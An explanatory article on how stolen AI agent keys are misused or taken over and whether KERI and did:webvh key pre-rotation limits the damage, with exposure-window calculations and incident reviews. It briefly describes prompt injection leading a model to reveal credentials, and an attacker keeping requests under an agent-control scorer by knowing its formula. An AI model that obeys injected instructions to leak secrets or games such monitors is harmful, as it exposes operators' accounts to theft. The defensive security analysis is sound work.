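# Pre-committed next keys for AI agent credentials: does key pre-rotation limit the damage when an agent's key is stolen?

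## Agent credentials and what happens when one is stolen

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by asking a large language model what to do next and then doing it, usually by calling an outside system such as a database, a mailbox or a supplier's ordering service. Those systems admit only callers they recognise, so the agent must present a credential, and a thief who copies it can often do whatever the agent could. Key pre-rotation, a technique for limiting the damage after such a theft, comes from decentralised key management, where the owner of an identity manages its keys without a central registry. Whether pre-rotation can help agents depends on which credentials they carry and which kind of damage is the concern.

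### The parties to a tool call

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) outline an agent's working loop in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A user or another program gives the agent a request. The agent process, meaning the running program, passes the request to the model along with descriptions of the available tools and any earlier results. The model's output specifies which tool to use, the process calls it, and the result goes back to the model as further context. The loop repeats until the task ends.

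The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for its keys. The *tool service* is the outside system that receives the agent's call and decides whether to accept it. The agent presents a *tool credential* to gain access, and the *issuer* is the party that provides this credential and can cancel or replace it. Often the tool service is its own issuer. It generates an API key (a long random string that gives a program access to the service's interface), and the operator pastes the key into the agent's settings. Under OAuth, a widely deployed standard for delegated access, the issuer is a separate authorisation server. The agent identifies itself to that server, receives an access token, and presents the token to the tool service, which either checks it directly or queries the server about it.

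The process makes the call, so the model never needs to see the credential. Kasselman and colleagues forbid the model from seeing it because of prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model may follow them and reveal the secret. Many agents break this rule. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) contrasts them with conventional applications, which confine a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. An agent also has a persistent conversation, documents from untrusted sources, execution traces and messages to other agents, and a secret can end up in any of them. Some users paste the key into the chat.

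### Bearer credentials and key-bound tokens

API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens are *bearer credentials*, which work for anyone who holds a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for bearer tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use. Theft of a token is harder to notice than theft of cash, because the owner still has the token after someone copies it.

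A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible. A certificate is an issuer's signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain party. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. It is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and any change to the data changes it completely.

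A *key-bound token* works only with a fresh signature by a particular private key. One such scheme for OAuth is DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) summarises DPoP as tying the access token to a key that the client holds, so that a stolen token is useless without that key. For example, anyone who finds a bearer token in a log file can use it until it expires, whereas using a key-bound token would also require a fresh signature by the private key.

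Key-binding makes a stolen token harmless unless the thief also has the private key. Malicious code that can read the agent's files may find both, and then key-binding gives no protection. Because key-binding leaves the theft of a key as serious as before, the rest of the argument concerns keys.

A credential's expiry is a time limit fixed in the credential itself, after which services refuse it. The issuer can also revoke a credential, which means cancelling it before it expires. *Rotation* means replacing the *current key*, the one whose signatures services accept now, with a new one while the identity stays the same. Kasselman and colleagues rely heavily on expiry. Revocation helps only if somebody notices the theft, but a credential that lasts minutes soon expires either way.

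### A purchasing agent loses its key

For example, a company might have a purchasing agent that watches stock levels and orders parts through a supplier's API. The agent has a key pair. The supplier keeps the public key under the company's account, and the agent signs every order with the private key, which is stored in a file on the agent's host machine. When an order arrives, the supplier checks the signature against the public key. If the signature is valid, the supplier ships the parts and bills the company.

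At 09:00 one morning, malicious code on the host reads the file and sends a copy to its author.

After the theft at 09:00, the agent still has its key and keeps ordering parts. The thief can now sign orders too, from a different machine, and the supplier cannot tell from a signature which of them produced it. Similar thefts have happened. In the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, one of five incidents that Ganesan reviews, malicious versions of a software package called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, using the AI command-line tools already installed there to look for secrets. According to Ganesan, the root cause was that any local process could read the tokens and keys on disk. Ganesan chose the five cases to illustrate different failures, so they don't show how often agents' keys are stolen.

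The first harm is *misuse*. The thief can keep ordering goods on the company's account and having them sent elsewhere until the supplier stops accepting the key. The *exposure window* is the time from the theft of a key until no tool service accepts it. If the supplier blocks the key at 11:00, the window is two hours, and the loss depends on how many orders a program can place in that time and on any spending limits.

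Much of that time may pass before anyone notices the theft. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, describes a similar scenario. An attacker gains the powers of a procurement agent, then modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent. The attacker gets in through a compromised tool and never copies a key, but a stolen key would delay detection for the same reason.

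The second harm is *takeover*. Suppose the supplier lets customers change their key online and accepts any change request signed with the current key, since only the customer is supposed to have that key. At 09:05 the thief generates a new key pair and uses the stolen key to sign a request to put the new public key on file. The supplier makes the change and rejects the agent's next order. When the company works out what has happened and tries to install a new key, the supplier refuses that request too, because the company can sign only with the retired key. The thief now has the account, including its credit terms and order history, and the company has to telephone the supplier and prove its identity some other way.

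This is possible because one key carries two powers. *Signing authority* is the power to act with the current key, here to place orders. *Rotation authority* is the power to decide which key comes next. The purchasing agent needs signing authority every few minutes and rotation authority perhaps a few times a year, but under the supplier's rule a thief who copies the key gets both.

The two harms make each other worse. A thief who has taken over the account can keep ordering because the company can no longer end the exposure window itself. But a remedy for one harm may do little for the other. If the supplier required a phone call before any key change, the takeover at 09:05 would fail, but the thief could still place orders until 11:00. A daily spending cap would limit the bill, but the company would still be locked out. Whether pre-rotation limits the damage from a stolen key therefore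 has to be answered separately for misuse and takeover.

Some credentials do not expose their operator to this kind of takeover. An operator usually replaces a plain API key on an account page behind a separate login, so a thief who has only the key can misuse it but cannot replace it. Protecting the choice of the next key therefore helps less with plain API keys.

### How operators keep agent credentials today

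The example of a private key in a readable file is realistic. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe practice that is, if anything, worse. They say that a long-lived API key or access token is often the fastest way to get an agent running, and that many organisations are under pressure to move fast. The agent then carries the key across networks and tools. Keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files, markdown files (plain-text documents with light formatting) and logs. Many people also give agents their own personal or company credentials, after which nobody can tell the agent's actions from theirs.

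Fisher and Galluzzo also note that organisations commonly run short-lived agents, but not all of them realise that the credentials should be equally short-lived. If an agent finishes its job in ten minutes and its key is valid for a year, a thief can use the key for the rest of the year. In their view, none of these problems is new. Long-lived tokens have caused serious security incidents for years, and the pattern is repeating with agents.

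The post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the field and gives no counts, but other work does. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. It found that 88% of the servers required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which still issues bearer tokens by default. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked secrets, reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them still valid. GitGuardian partly blames the instructions in popular setup guides to write the key directly into the file. Internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets.

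In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 "skills" from one marketplace. Skills are downloadable bundles of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. They found credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%. Of the 1,371 issues caused by vulnerable code, not malice, 73.5% were debugging statements that print a secret. In ordinary software, such a statement puts the secret on a developer's screen. Agent frameworks capture printed output and feed it to the model, so the secret enters the conversation, and someone talking to the agent can ask for it. A developer used to ordinary software is unlikely to think of guarding against this.

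Deleting a leaked secret does not end the exposure, because copies survive. Chen and colleagues found that credentials which developers had removed from 107 original repositories persisted across more than 50 independent copies of the code. Somebody has to revoke the credential, and operators are slow to do it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested a set of secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. The figure covers leaked secrets in general, most of which probably had nothing to do with agents. Still, a better way of choosing the next key could not have shortened these exposures of more than three years, because nobody had tried to replace the secrets.

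Even an operator who acts quickly may still have to replace a stolen key separately on each platform. In *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, a position paper that the Decentralized Identity Foundation published in July 2026, Saucier writes that an agent with a compromised key "has no clean rotation path that other systems will recognize". The Foundation develops standards for identifiers that their owners control without an account at a provider. According to Saucier, an agent working across two platforms has a separate local account on each, often with nothing to link the two. If the purchasing agent dealt with four suppliers, the company would have to replace its key through four different procedures, and any supplier that had not yet heard would keep accepting the stolen one. Saucier argues that longer-lived API keys and platform-issued "agent accounts" do not help, because each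 still belongs to the platform that issued it.

The paper comes from an organisation that promotes its own standards as the solution, and it offers no measurements. Kasselman and colleagues are more optimistic. They also criticise static API keys, which they call an antipattern partly because the keys are hard to rotate, but they think existing standards are enough. Under these standards, an issuer gives the agent short-lived credentials and renews them automatically, and the tool services trust the issuer, so they don't have to remember any particular key. Saucier's complaint applies mainly where there is no such issuer and each service keeps its own record of the agent's key, as the supplier in the example does. There, whether a key change can be trusted depends on the rule for accepting it.

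Pre-rotation is meant to prevent a thief who has copied the current key from choosing the next one, so the operator can replace the stolen key and keep the identity. This protection does not cover orders the thief signs before the supplier learns that the key has changed.

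## How the next key is committed, revealed and checked

Pre-rotation is part of KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), a protocol for identities that no company or registry issues. Smith (2019) set out the scheme in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*. Smith also wrote the current text, version 1.1 of the *KERI specification* from Trust over IP, a foundation that develops standards for digital identity.

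Smith starts from the weakness through which the purchasing company lost its account. If the current key can authorise its own replacement, anyone who steals that key can replace it. A common remedy is a second key pair that the operator uses only for rotations. But every rotation exposes that key further, so after some years it needs replacing too, and a third key has to authorise that. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KID0005*, a commentary on KERI's design, describes this as an infinite regress of ever higher tiers of keys. Pre-rotation avoids the regress because each key authorises only one rotation, and the operator commits to the key's successor in the same step.

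### The first event

Suppose the company in the example sets up its purchasing agent under KERI. Before the agent places any orders, the company does the following:

1. It creates two key pairs, numbered 0 and 1.
2. It writes a first event containing public key 0, the hash of public key 1, and a blank space for the agent's identifier.
3. It fills the blank with a row of # characters, hashes the whole event, and puts the result where the # characters were. This hash is the identifier.
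4. It signs the event with private key 0 and publishes it.

With H for the hash function, the event looks like this:

```
event 0    = (0, identifier, public key 0, H(public key 1))
             signed with private key 0
identifier = H(event 0 with # characters in place of the identifier)
```

The *commitment*, H(public key 1), fixes the next key without revealing it. The agent receives private key 0 and starts ordering, while the company stores key pair 1 somewhere else. The company must keep both keys in that pair secret, even the public key, which would normally be shared.

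The identifier is derived from a hash of the whole of event 0, including the commitment to the next key. If a thief rewrites event 0 with a different commitment, the hash changes and gives a different identifier, one the supplier has never dealt with. KERI also permits identifiers that are just the first public key. These protect the commitment less well, because a thief with key 0 could sign a second, equally valid event 0 with a different commitment for the same identifier.

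### A rotation and the verifier's checks

To rotate, the company first creates key pair 2 and stores it. Then it writes the next event, which reveals public key 1 and commits to public key 2:

```
event 1 = (1, identifier, H(event 0), public key 1, H(public key 2))
          signed with private key 1
```

Key 1 is now the current key, and key 2 is the next key. Later rotations follow the same pattern. Together the events form the *key event log*, in which each event after the first contains the hash of the one before. The rotation doesn't use private key 0, so the company can replace key 0 even if it has lost its own copy. The company creates key 2 before it reveals key 1, so it never has to publish a rotation without a new next key in reserve.

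A verifier is anyone who has to work out which key is current, here the supplier. For each customer it saves the identifier and the latest event's number, hash, public key and commitment. When a rotation arrives, the supplier runs five checks. In simplified form, for a single key and a log that contains only key changes, they are:

```
accept_rotation(event, signature, saved):
    1. event.identifier    == saved.identifier
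    2. event.number        == saved.number + 1
    3. event.previous_hash == saved.event_hash
    4. H(event.public_key) == saved.commitment
    5. signature_is_valid(event.public_key, event, signature)

    if any check fails: reject the event
    otherwise: save its number, hash, public key and commitment
```

At 09:05 the thief, who holds only key 0, generates a key pair X and writes a version of event 1 containing public key X. The log is public, so the thief can copy the identifier, the number and the previous hash, and checks 1 to 3 pass. Check 4 fails because H(public key X) is not the saved commitment. Signing with key 0 doesn't help, since the supplier never tests a rotation against the old key. Putting public key 0 in the event would also fail check 4, because its hash doesn't match the commitment either. Only public key 1 would pass. The thief doesn't know it, and even if the thief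 learned it, the event would fail check 5 without private key 1.

So the takeover fails, although the supplier continues to accept orders signed with key 0 until it receives the company's own event 1.

*Pre-Rotation*, one developer's model of check 4 in the proof language Lean, includes a proof that a correctly committed key always passes. The listed theorems don't cover a thief's key. Rejecting that key depends on the assumption that nobody can find a second key with the same hash as the committed one. This is a safe assumption because standard hash functions are designed to have this property.

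### Two thresholds for one rotation

With a single next key, one theft or one broken disk is enough to lose control of the identity. KERI therefore allows several keys in each role. Every event that sets keys contains a list of current keys, a list of hashes of next keys, and a threshold for each list. A rotation has to satisfy both the next-key threshold from the earlier event and the current-key threshold in the new one.

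For example, event 0 might list the hashes of three next keys, D, E and F, and require any two of them for a rotation. If the person who holds F is travelling when the company needs to rotate, the company can write event 1 with D, E and a new key, G, as the current keys, and set the new threshold at any two of these three.

If D and E sign event 1, their signatures meet both thresholds, because D and E are two of the three committed keys and two of the three new current keys. If D and G sign instead, they meet the new threshold but not the earlier one, because only D was among the committed keys, so the verifier rejects the event. If the company had set the new threshold at three, D and E would have met the earlier threshold but not the new one, and G would have had to sign too.

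Under the earlier threshold, a thief who steals only one of D, E and F cannot rotate, and so cannot choose the successor. The new threshold requires the company to show that enough of the new keys can sign before they take over.

Key F stays hidden, so the company can list its hash again in event 1 and use the key later. Key G joins without an earlier commitment, which is safe because two committed keys approved it. *Pre-Rotation* covers only a simpler case, in which the number of revealed keys must equal the number of commitments. An older KERI format, described in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Next Key Configuration Commitment*, combined the threshold and all the next keys into one hash. Version 1.1 lists a separate hash for each key.

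The keys can also have unequal weights. In an example from Trust over IP, three ordinary keys count for 1/2 each and two reserve keys count for 1/4 each, and the weights of the keys that sign must add up to at least 1. Any two ordinary keys are enough. If only one ordinary key is available, both reserve keys must sign with it. An escrow service could hold a reserve key and use it only in an emergency. A key can also have a weight of zero in the new current list, so that its holder approves the rotation but gains no power to sign anything afterwards.

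### Why the next public key stays hidden

Event 0 contains a hash of public key 1, rather than the key itself, to stop attackers who can calculate a private key from its public key. Ordinary computers cannot do this for the elliptic-curve keys in common use, but a large enough quantum computer could. Publishing the key itself would commit the company to it just as firmly, and check 4 would then simply compare two keys.

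Such an attacker could calculate the private key from any known public key, so if event 0 contained public key 1, they could publish a valid rotation. Because event 0 contains only H(public key 1), they would have to reverse the hash first. A quantum method called Grover's algorithm speeds this up, but a 256-bit hash would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Trust over IP calculates that a million supercomputers, each trying about 10¹⁵ values a second, would need more than eight billion years to try 2¹²⁸ values. Smith's claim that quantum computers have no advantage in reversing a hash is therefore slightly too strong. Smith cites an analysis by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, but as Smith describes it, that analysis concerns collisions, meaning two inputs with the same hash.

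The hidden keys also let the company recover if quantum computers arrive unexpectedly. The company reveals the next keys it had already committed to and uses them to authorise one last rotation, which gives them zero signing weight and lists new, quantum-resistant keys as current. An attacker can then start calculating the private keys that match the revealed keys, but will be too late if the rotation spreads before the calculation finishes.

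This is a minor benefit for an agent's operator. The thief in the example read a file, and hiding public key 1 would not have helped if that file had also contained private key 1.

### Conflicting histories

The five checks compare a new event with the verifier's saved copy of the log, so a thief may be able to deceive a verifier whose copy is out of date. Suppose the company has rotated to key 1, the agent now uses it, and the thief steals that key too. Because the company committed to key 1 in event 0, the thief can write and correctly sign another version of event 1 that has the same public key but commits to the thief's own key X. A supplier that has seen only event 0 would accept this version, and would then accept further rotations only from the thief.

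If the supplier already has the genuine event 1, it expects event 2 next, so the forgery fails at check 2. KERI generalizes this as the *first-seen rule*, under which a verifier keeps the first valid version of an event it receives and rejects later ones.

The rule has an exception for entries in a key event log that the current key signs without changing any keys, such as an entry that registers a document. If a thief adds such entries with a stolen key, the company can publish a rotation at the same position in the log. The rotation supersedes the thief's entries, which remain in the log on a disputed branch. But a rotation cannot supersede another rotation, except in delegated identities, where a parent identity approves each key change.

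The thief can therefore succeed only if their version reaches the verifier before the genuine one. Trust over IP says an event spreads across the network in seconds at most. That is realistic for verifiers that receive events as they appear. A supplier that fetches its customers' logs once a week could be days behind, which would give the thief days longer.

*Witnesses* are servers that help verifiers keep up with new events. The operator names them in the first event, can replace them at a rotation, and sends each new event to all of them. A witness checks the event, signs a receipt for the first valid version it sees, and refuses to sign a conflicting one. The operator also sets how many receipts an event needs before verifiers should accept it.

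With five witnesses and four required receipts, any two groups of four share at least three members. Two versions of event 1 could both collect enough receipts only if three witnesses broke the rule and signed both. The company can therefore tolerate two dishonest witnesses without two conflicting histories being accepted, and it can still rotate while one witness is offline. Requiring only three receipts would let it rotate with two witnesses offline, but then a single dishonest witness could be enough to produce a conflict. According to Trust over IP, collecting all the receipts and passing them round takes at most two exchanges per witness, or ten in this case.

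Witnesses cannot verify who is holding a key, so if they accept any correctly signed event, they will also give receipts for new entries that a thief signs with the current key. An operator can prevent this by having each witness require a second proof of identity, such as a separate password, before it accepts an event. A thief would then have to steal enough of these proofs as well.

A company that deals with only a few suppliers may not need witnesses, because it can send each event directly to the suppliers, and the copy each one saves serves the same purpose.

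Verifiers can also protect themselves by consulting *watchers*, servers that keep copies of logs but that the operator did not appoint. If two different versions of the same event are both correctly signed, either someone else has the keys or the operator signed both. KERI calls this duplicity. One surviving copy of the genuine event is enough to expose a later forgery, so a thief has to keep the verifier from seeing any such copy.

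Trust over IP advises verifiers not to trust an identity once they have evidence of duplicity. This protects the supplier more than the company. The supplier can't tell from the two versions which one the company wrote, and if it received the thief's version first, it has the wrong one on file. The company would then have to establish which version is its own by some other means, such as a phone call, as it would without pre-rotation.

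### A simpler variant: did:webvh

A full KERI verifier has to replay logs, add up weighted signatures and check receipts. *The did:webvh DID Method* (Curran, Jordan and colleagues) describes a lighter design that uses ordinary web hosting. A DID (decentralised identifier) is a standard form of identifier that leads to a document containing the owner's public keys. Under did:webvh, the owner publishes a log of all versions of that document as a file on a website. Version 1.0 was released with complete implementations in Python, TypeScript and Rust (Decentralized Identity Foundation, *DIF celebrates v1.0 release of did:webvh, with 3 complete implementations*).

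Each log entry can list the keys that may change the log, in `updateKeys`, and the hashes that commit to the next entry's keys, in `nextKeyHashes`. With pre-rotation switched on, a verifier hashes every key in the new `updateKeys` and checks that each hash appears in the previous entry's `nextKeyHashes`. One of the newly revealed keys must sign the entry. As in KERI, the identifier contains a hash derived from the first entry, and each later entry depends on the hash of the one before. Normally, an entry that omits `updateKeys` inherits the old list. Under pre-rotation, Curran and colleagues require verifiers to reject such an entry, because otherwise a thief could keep using the old keys and ignore the commitment.

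However, there are no thresholds, so any one key in `updateKeys` can sign an entry alone. If the company commits to three next keys in case it loses one, a thief who steals any of the three can take over. Under a two-of-three rule in KERI, the thief would need to steal two. The company also cannot add an uncommitted key the way it added G.

Pre-rotation is optional in did:webvh. Without it, the keys from the previous entry authorise the next one, and a thief who has one of those keys can replace them all, as at 09:05. A supplier therefore has to check the log to see whether a customer has this protection. The owner can switch pre-rotation off by publishing an empty `nextKeyHashes`, but that entry must still satisfy the existing commitment, so a thief with only the old key cannot switch it off.

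Witnesses are optional too. They matter most if a thief gets both the update keys and the web server. The thief could then rewrite the log's history, and a verifier without an earlier copy would have nothing to compare it with. Each witness keeps its own copy of the log and should refuse to approve an entry that does not follow from that copy.

The simpler design also requires the operator to use the next key more often. In KERI, the current key can add ordinary entries by itself. Under did:webvh with pre-rotation, every new log entry has to satisfy the commitment, even if it only changes a service's web address, so the operator would have to fetch the next key from storage for each edit.

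The keys in `updateKeys` need not be the ones the agent uses for its daily work. The company could list the agent's ordering key in the document and keep the update keys off the agent's machine. A thief who copied the ordering key could then place orders but could not change the log, even with pre-rotation switched off. Pre-rotation would still protect the company if someone stole an update key.

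## What a thief can do with a stolen key, and for how long

A thief who copies the purchasing agent's current key can place orders but cannot choose the next key. Trust over IP's KERI specification works through the consequences of four kinds of theft, in which the thief gets either a signing key or a next key, before or after a rotation retires it. In the table, an old next key is one that has already authorised a rotation.

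| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | What stops it | Can the operator recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current signing key | New orders, and log entries that change no keys | For orders, nothing until a rotation takes effect. For log entries, witnesses that require a second proof of identity | Yes, by rotating to the next key. Executed orders stay executed |
| Next key, before its first use | A valid rotation to the thief's own keys and witnesses | Only the secrecy of the key, or a threshold that calls for several keys | Often not |
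| Old signing key | A different version of an old log entry | Witnesses, and any surviving copy of the genuine entry | Yes, if the genuine entry reached verifiers first |
| Old next key | A different version of an old rotation | Any surviving copy of the genuine rotation | Yes, if the genuine rotation reached verifiers first |

### Theft of the current key

This happened to the purchasing company at 09:00. Trust over IP considers the theft recoverable because the company still has the next key. The company publishes a rotation to that key, which also supersedes any entries the thief has added to the log.

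But the agent sends an order for parts straight to the supplier instead of entering it in the log, and the supplier checks the signature and ships. If the thief has ordered forty pumps and the supplier has delivered them, the company can dispute the bill, but no later event in the log can undo the delivery. Pre-rotation prevents the takeover, but it doesn't limit misuse of the stolen key until the rotation takes effect.

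Witnesses don't help with orders either, because the supplier never checks an order with them. The company and the supplier could agree that the agent would enter a hash of each order in the log, and that the supplier would ship only after enough witnesses had given receipts for the entry. But if the witnesses required a second proof of identity, the agent would have to supply it every few minutes, so it would probably be on the same host as the key, where the malicious code could read it too.

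### Theft of the next key

Suppose instead that the thief copies private key 1 before the company has used it. The thief writes an event 1 that reveals public key 1, commits to the thief's own key X, and replaces the company's witnesses with the thief's servers. This event passes all five of the supplier's checks. When the company publishes its own event 1, the supplier already has the thief's valid one and rejects the company's as a conflict.

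Trust over IP says that such a theft may "effectively and irreversibly capture control of the identifier". A supplier's staff can override any key on an ordinary customer account, so one phone call may be enough to restore the company's access. KERI has no central authority to do this, so the company would have to create a new identifier and persuade each supplier to move its account across. This is a nuisance with four suppliers that know the company, but it would be far worse for an agent dealing with hundreds of services that know it only by its identifier.

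If a rotation needs two of three next keys, a thief with only one cannot rotate. An identity that needs a parent identity's approval can recover with the parent's help. The company can also keep control if it learns of the theft before the thief acts. If it finds that a backup drive containing key 1 is missing, for example, it can rotate to key 1 immediately and then to key 2, which it keeps elsewhere. Suppliers that receive these rotations first will reject the thief's version.

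Trust over IP considers the theft of an unused next key extremely difficult. The key signs nothing before the rotation, so an attacker cannot study it in use. They must steal it from storage or capture it during its first signature, for instance with a side-channel attack, which recovers a key from by-products of the computation such as timing or power consumption.

This reasoning holds only if the operator stores the two private keys separately. If the company had saved both in one folder, the malicious code would have copied both at 09:00, and the takeover at 09:05 would have succeeded.

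### Theft of a retired key

Once the supplier knows that the company has rotated to key 1, it refuses new orders signed with key 0. A thief with key 0 can still try to falsify earlier records, for example by signing a different version of an old log entry that registered a document. This works only if the verifier cannot find the genuine entry and any witnesses break their rule.

Orders outside the log can be backdated. If the supplier accepts late-arriving orders dated before the rotation, a thief can sign one with key 0. The supplier can prevent this by checking each order against the key that is current when the order arrives.

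An old next key is more dangerous than an old signing key because a thief can use it to forge a rotation, like the false event 1 described earlier. Witnesses add no protection against this, since the forged rotation can replace them.

In the simple scheme, this danger applies to the agent's everyday key. Key 1 starts as the next key, authorises event 1, and then signs orders, so it may stay on the agent's host for weeks after the rotation. Trust over IP suggests using each rotation key only once. Event 1 would give key 1 no signing weight and list a separate new key for the agent. Key 1 would sign only that event and never need to be on the agent's host. A thief who broke into the host would find only a key that had never authorised a rotation.

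The company can also ask each supplier for a signed receipt for its latest rotation. If a thief later deletes the supplier's copy of the log, the company can show the supplier its own receipt and restore the correct history.

### How long the thief has

Theft of an agent's current key is probably the most common of the four cases, because the agent needs that key on its machine all the time. The damage then depends largely on how long tool services keep accepting the key.

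*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a standard for checking each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. Fernandez calls the time between a key's compromise and its revocation an "irrecoverable exposure interval", during which the thief can sign tokens that nobody can distinguish from genuine ones. The protocol checks a token when the agent presents it, so once a service learns of the revocation, it also rejects tokens the thief signed earlier. The protocol cannot undo actions the thief has already completed. Fernandez is writing here about an institution's main key, but the same is true of an agent's key, with or without pre-rotation.

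For a key that stays valid until someone replaces it, the exposure window has four parts:

```
exposure window = time to detect the theft
                + time to rotate the key
                + time for the slowest tool service to learn of the rotation
                + grace window
```

The grace window helps the operator by letting services accept calls that the agent signed before the rotation, and calls from any copy of the agent that has not yet received the new key. The formula assumes that a service starts the grace window when it learns of the rotation. If the window starts at the rotation itself, the last two parts overlap and only the longer one counts.

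A token that the thief cannot renew has a simpler limit:

```
exposure window = the smaller of: remaining lifetime of the token
                                  time until revocation takes effect
```

The table compares several kinds of credential, assuming that the thief makes ten calls a minute, the company detects the theft after six hours and rotates the key instantly, and every service receives notice of the rotation immediately. The one-hour grace window comes from a prototype identity system for agents.

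| Credential | Time available to the thief | Calls by the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Static key that only the operator can replace | 6 hours | 3,600 |
| Pre-rotated key, no grace window | 6 hours | 3,600 |
| Pre-rotated key, one-hour grace window | 7 hours | 4,200 |
| 15-minute token that the thief cannot renew | At most 15 minutes | At most 150 |
| Key whose thief can install a successor | Until someone outside the system intervenes | No fixed limit |

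Pre-rotation does not reduce the 3,600 calls, because it doesn't help the company detect the theft sooner. The extra 600 calls in the third row come from the grace window, and a static key with the same window would allow them too. Under the supplier's original rule, shown in the last row, the thief could install a successor key at 09:05 and keep ordering until the company proved its identity by phone. The benefit of pre-rotation is that the company can end the misuse itself as soon as it knows about the theft.

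The short-lived token does best because it expires whether or not anyone has noticed the theft. The figure of 150 applies when the thief copies the token at the moment of issue. If the theft happens at a random point in the token's life, the average is 75. But the thief has six hours again if they also copy whatever the agent uses to obtain new tokens, or can still read the agent's files and take each new token as it arrives.

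An operator can get some of the same benefit from pre-rotation by rotating keys on a schedule. If the company changed the key every hour, with a one-hour grace window, an undetected thief could use a stolen key for at most two hours, or 1,200 calls. This also works only if the thief cannot copy the new key.

These results depend on how often suppliers fetch the company's log and how quickly the company detects a theft. If one supplier fetches the log only once a day, it may accept the stolen key for another 24 hours. Even with no grace window, a thief calling that supplier would have up to 30 hours, enough for 18,000 calls. If the company could detect thefts within half an hour, a one-hour grace window would account for 600 of the thief's 900 calls, and shortening it would be the best improvement.

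Fernandez's protocol handles the grace window with two kinds of rotation. In a routine rotation, both keys remain valid for up to seven days. After a known compromise, an emergency rotation revokes the old key with no overlap. If the company in the example used a routine rotation after the theft and allowed the full seven days, the thief would have 174 hours, enough for 104,400 calls. The overlap also helps a thief nobody has noticed, because the operator has no reason to choose an emergency rotation.

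Ten calls a minute is also an assumption, and a thief's program might be much faster. A service can limit the damage by watching the rate and pattern of calls. Fernandez sent 500 requests, each acceptable on its own, to a system that judged every request separately, and it approved all 500. The Agent Control Protocol, which takes earlier requests into account, let two through without human review and began refusing outright after eleven. However, Fernandez also showed that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can keep every request within the rules and never trigger a refusal, so this kind of limit would work better against a hasty thief than a patient one.

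### Detection and revocation in practice

Six hours is a realistic detection time. On 20 October 2026, an attacker partly escaped the isolation around a software build at Railway, a cloud hosting company, and read a credential that belonged to the build servers. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the break-in at 07:28 UTC. An alert about unusual calls reached the engineer on duty at 13:58, six and a half hours later, and the company revoked and replaced the credential at 17:28, after another three and a half hours. A thief making ten calls a minute could have made 6,000 calls in that time.

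Railway never lost control of the credential and could have replaced it at any time, so a committed next key would not have shortened the ten hours.

Replacing the credential did not undo the harm, either. Railway had intended it only for finishing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it, and the attacker used that system to read secrets from other builds. The attacker also copied a repository containing the code of many of Railway's internal services, which, according to Cooper and colleagues, helped the attacker find further weaknesses. Railway did not fully remove the attacker until 09:24 the next day. By then the attacker had decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker was looking for keys to AI providers' services, which could be sold.

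A theft of OAuth tokens in 2025 went unnoticed for longer. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, and connected it to customers' records in Salesforce, a sales database. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies between 8 August and at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue "today" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens the same day.

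The attackers therefore had at least twelve days between first use and revocation, nearly all of them before detection. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's client alert, says they had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. If they took the tokens during those months, the exposure window was at least seven weeks.

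Here too, the attackers used the tokens as they were, and revocation worked once Salesloft knew about the problem. Shorter token lifetimes might not have been enough, because the revoked tokens included refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who has a refresh token can keep renewing access.

The Drift case also shows why the slowest service matters. By 28 August, Larsen and colleagues had confirmed that the attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens separately. The attackers had also searched the exported Salesforce data for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking the Drift tokens would not have disabled any they found, so each would have had its own exposure window.

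### Incomplete rotations

Some operators act quickly but miss a credential. On 11 May 2026, malicious code leaked credentials from build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Grafana Labs rotated every credential it believed the leak had affected, but its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company missed one, which belonged to an automated account.

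The attacker first used that credential on 14 May, two and a half days after the leak, and began copying the company's repositories later that day. Grafana Labs found out on 16 May because the attacker had published a ransom demand the evening before. After confirming the compromise, it suspended or replaced all the affected credentials it knew of in less than two hours, but the exposure window was still five days. The attacker did not take over any rotation, and pre-rotation could not have helped because nobody knew the key had to be rotated.

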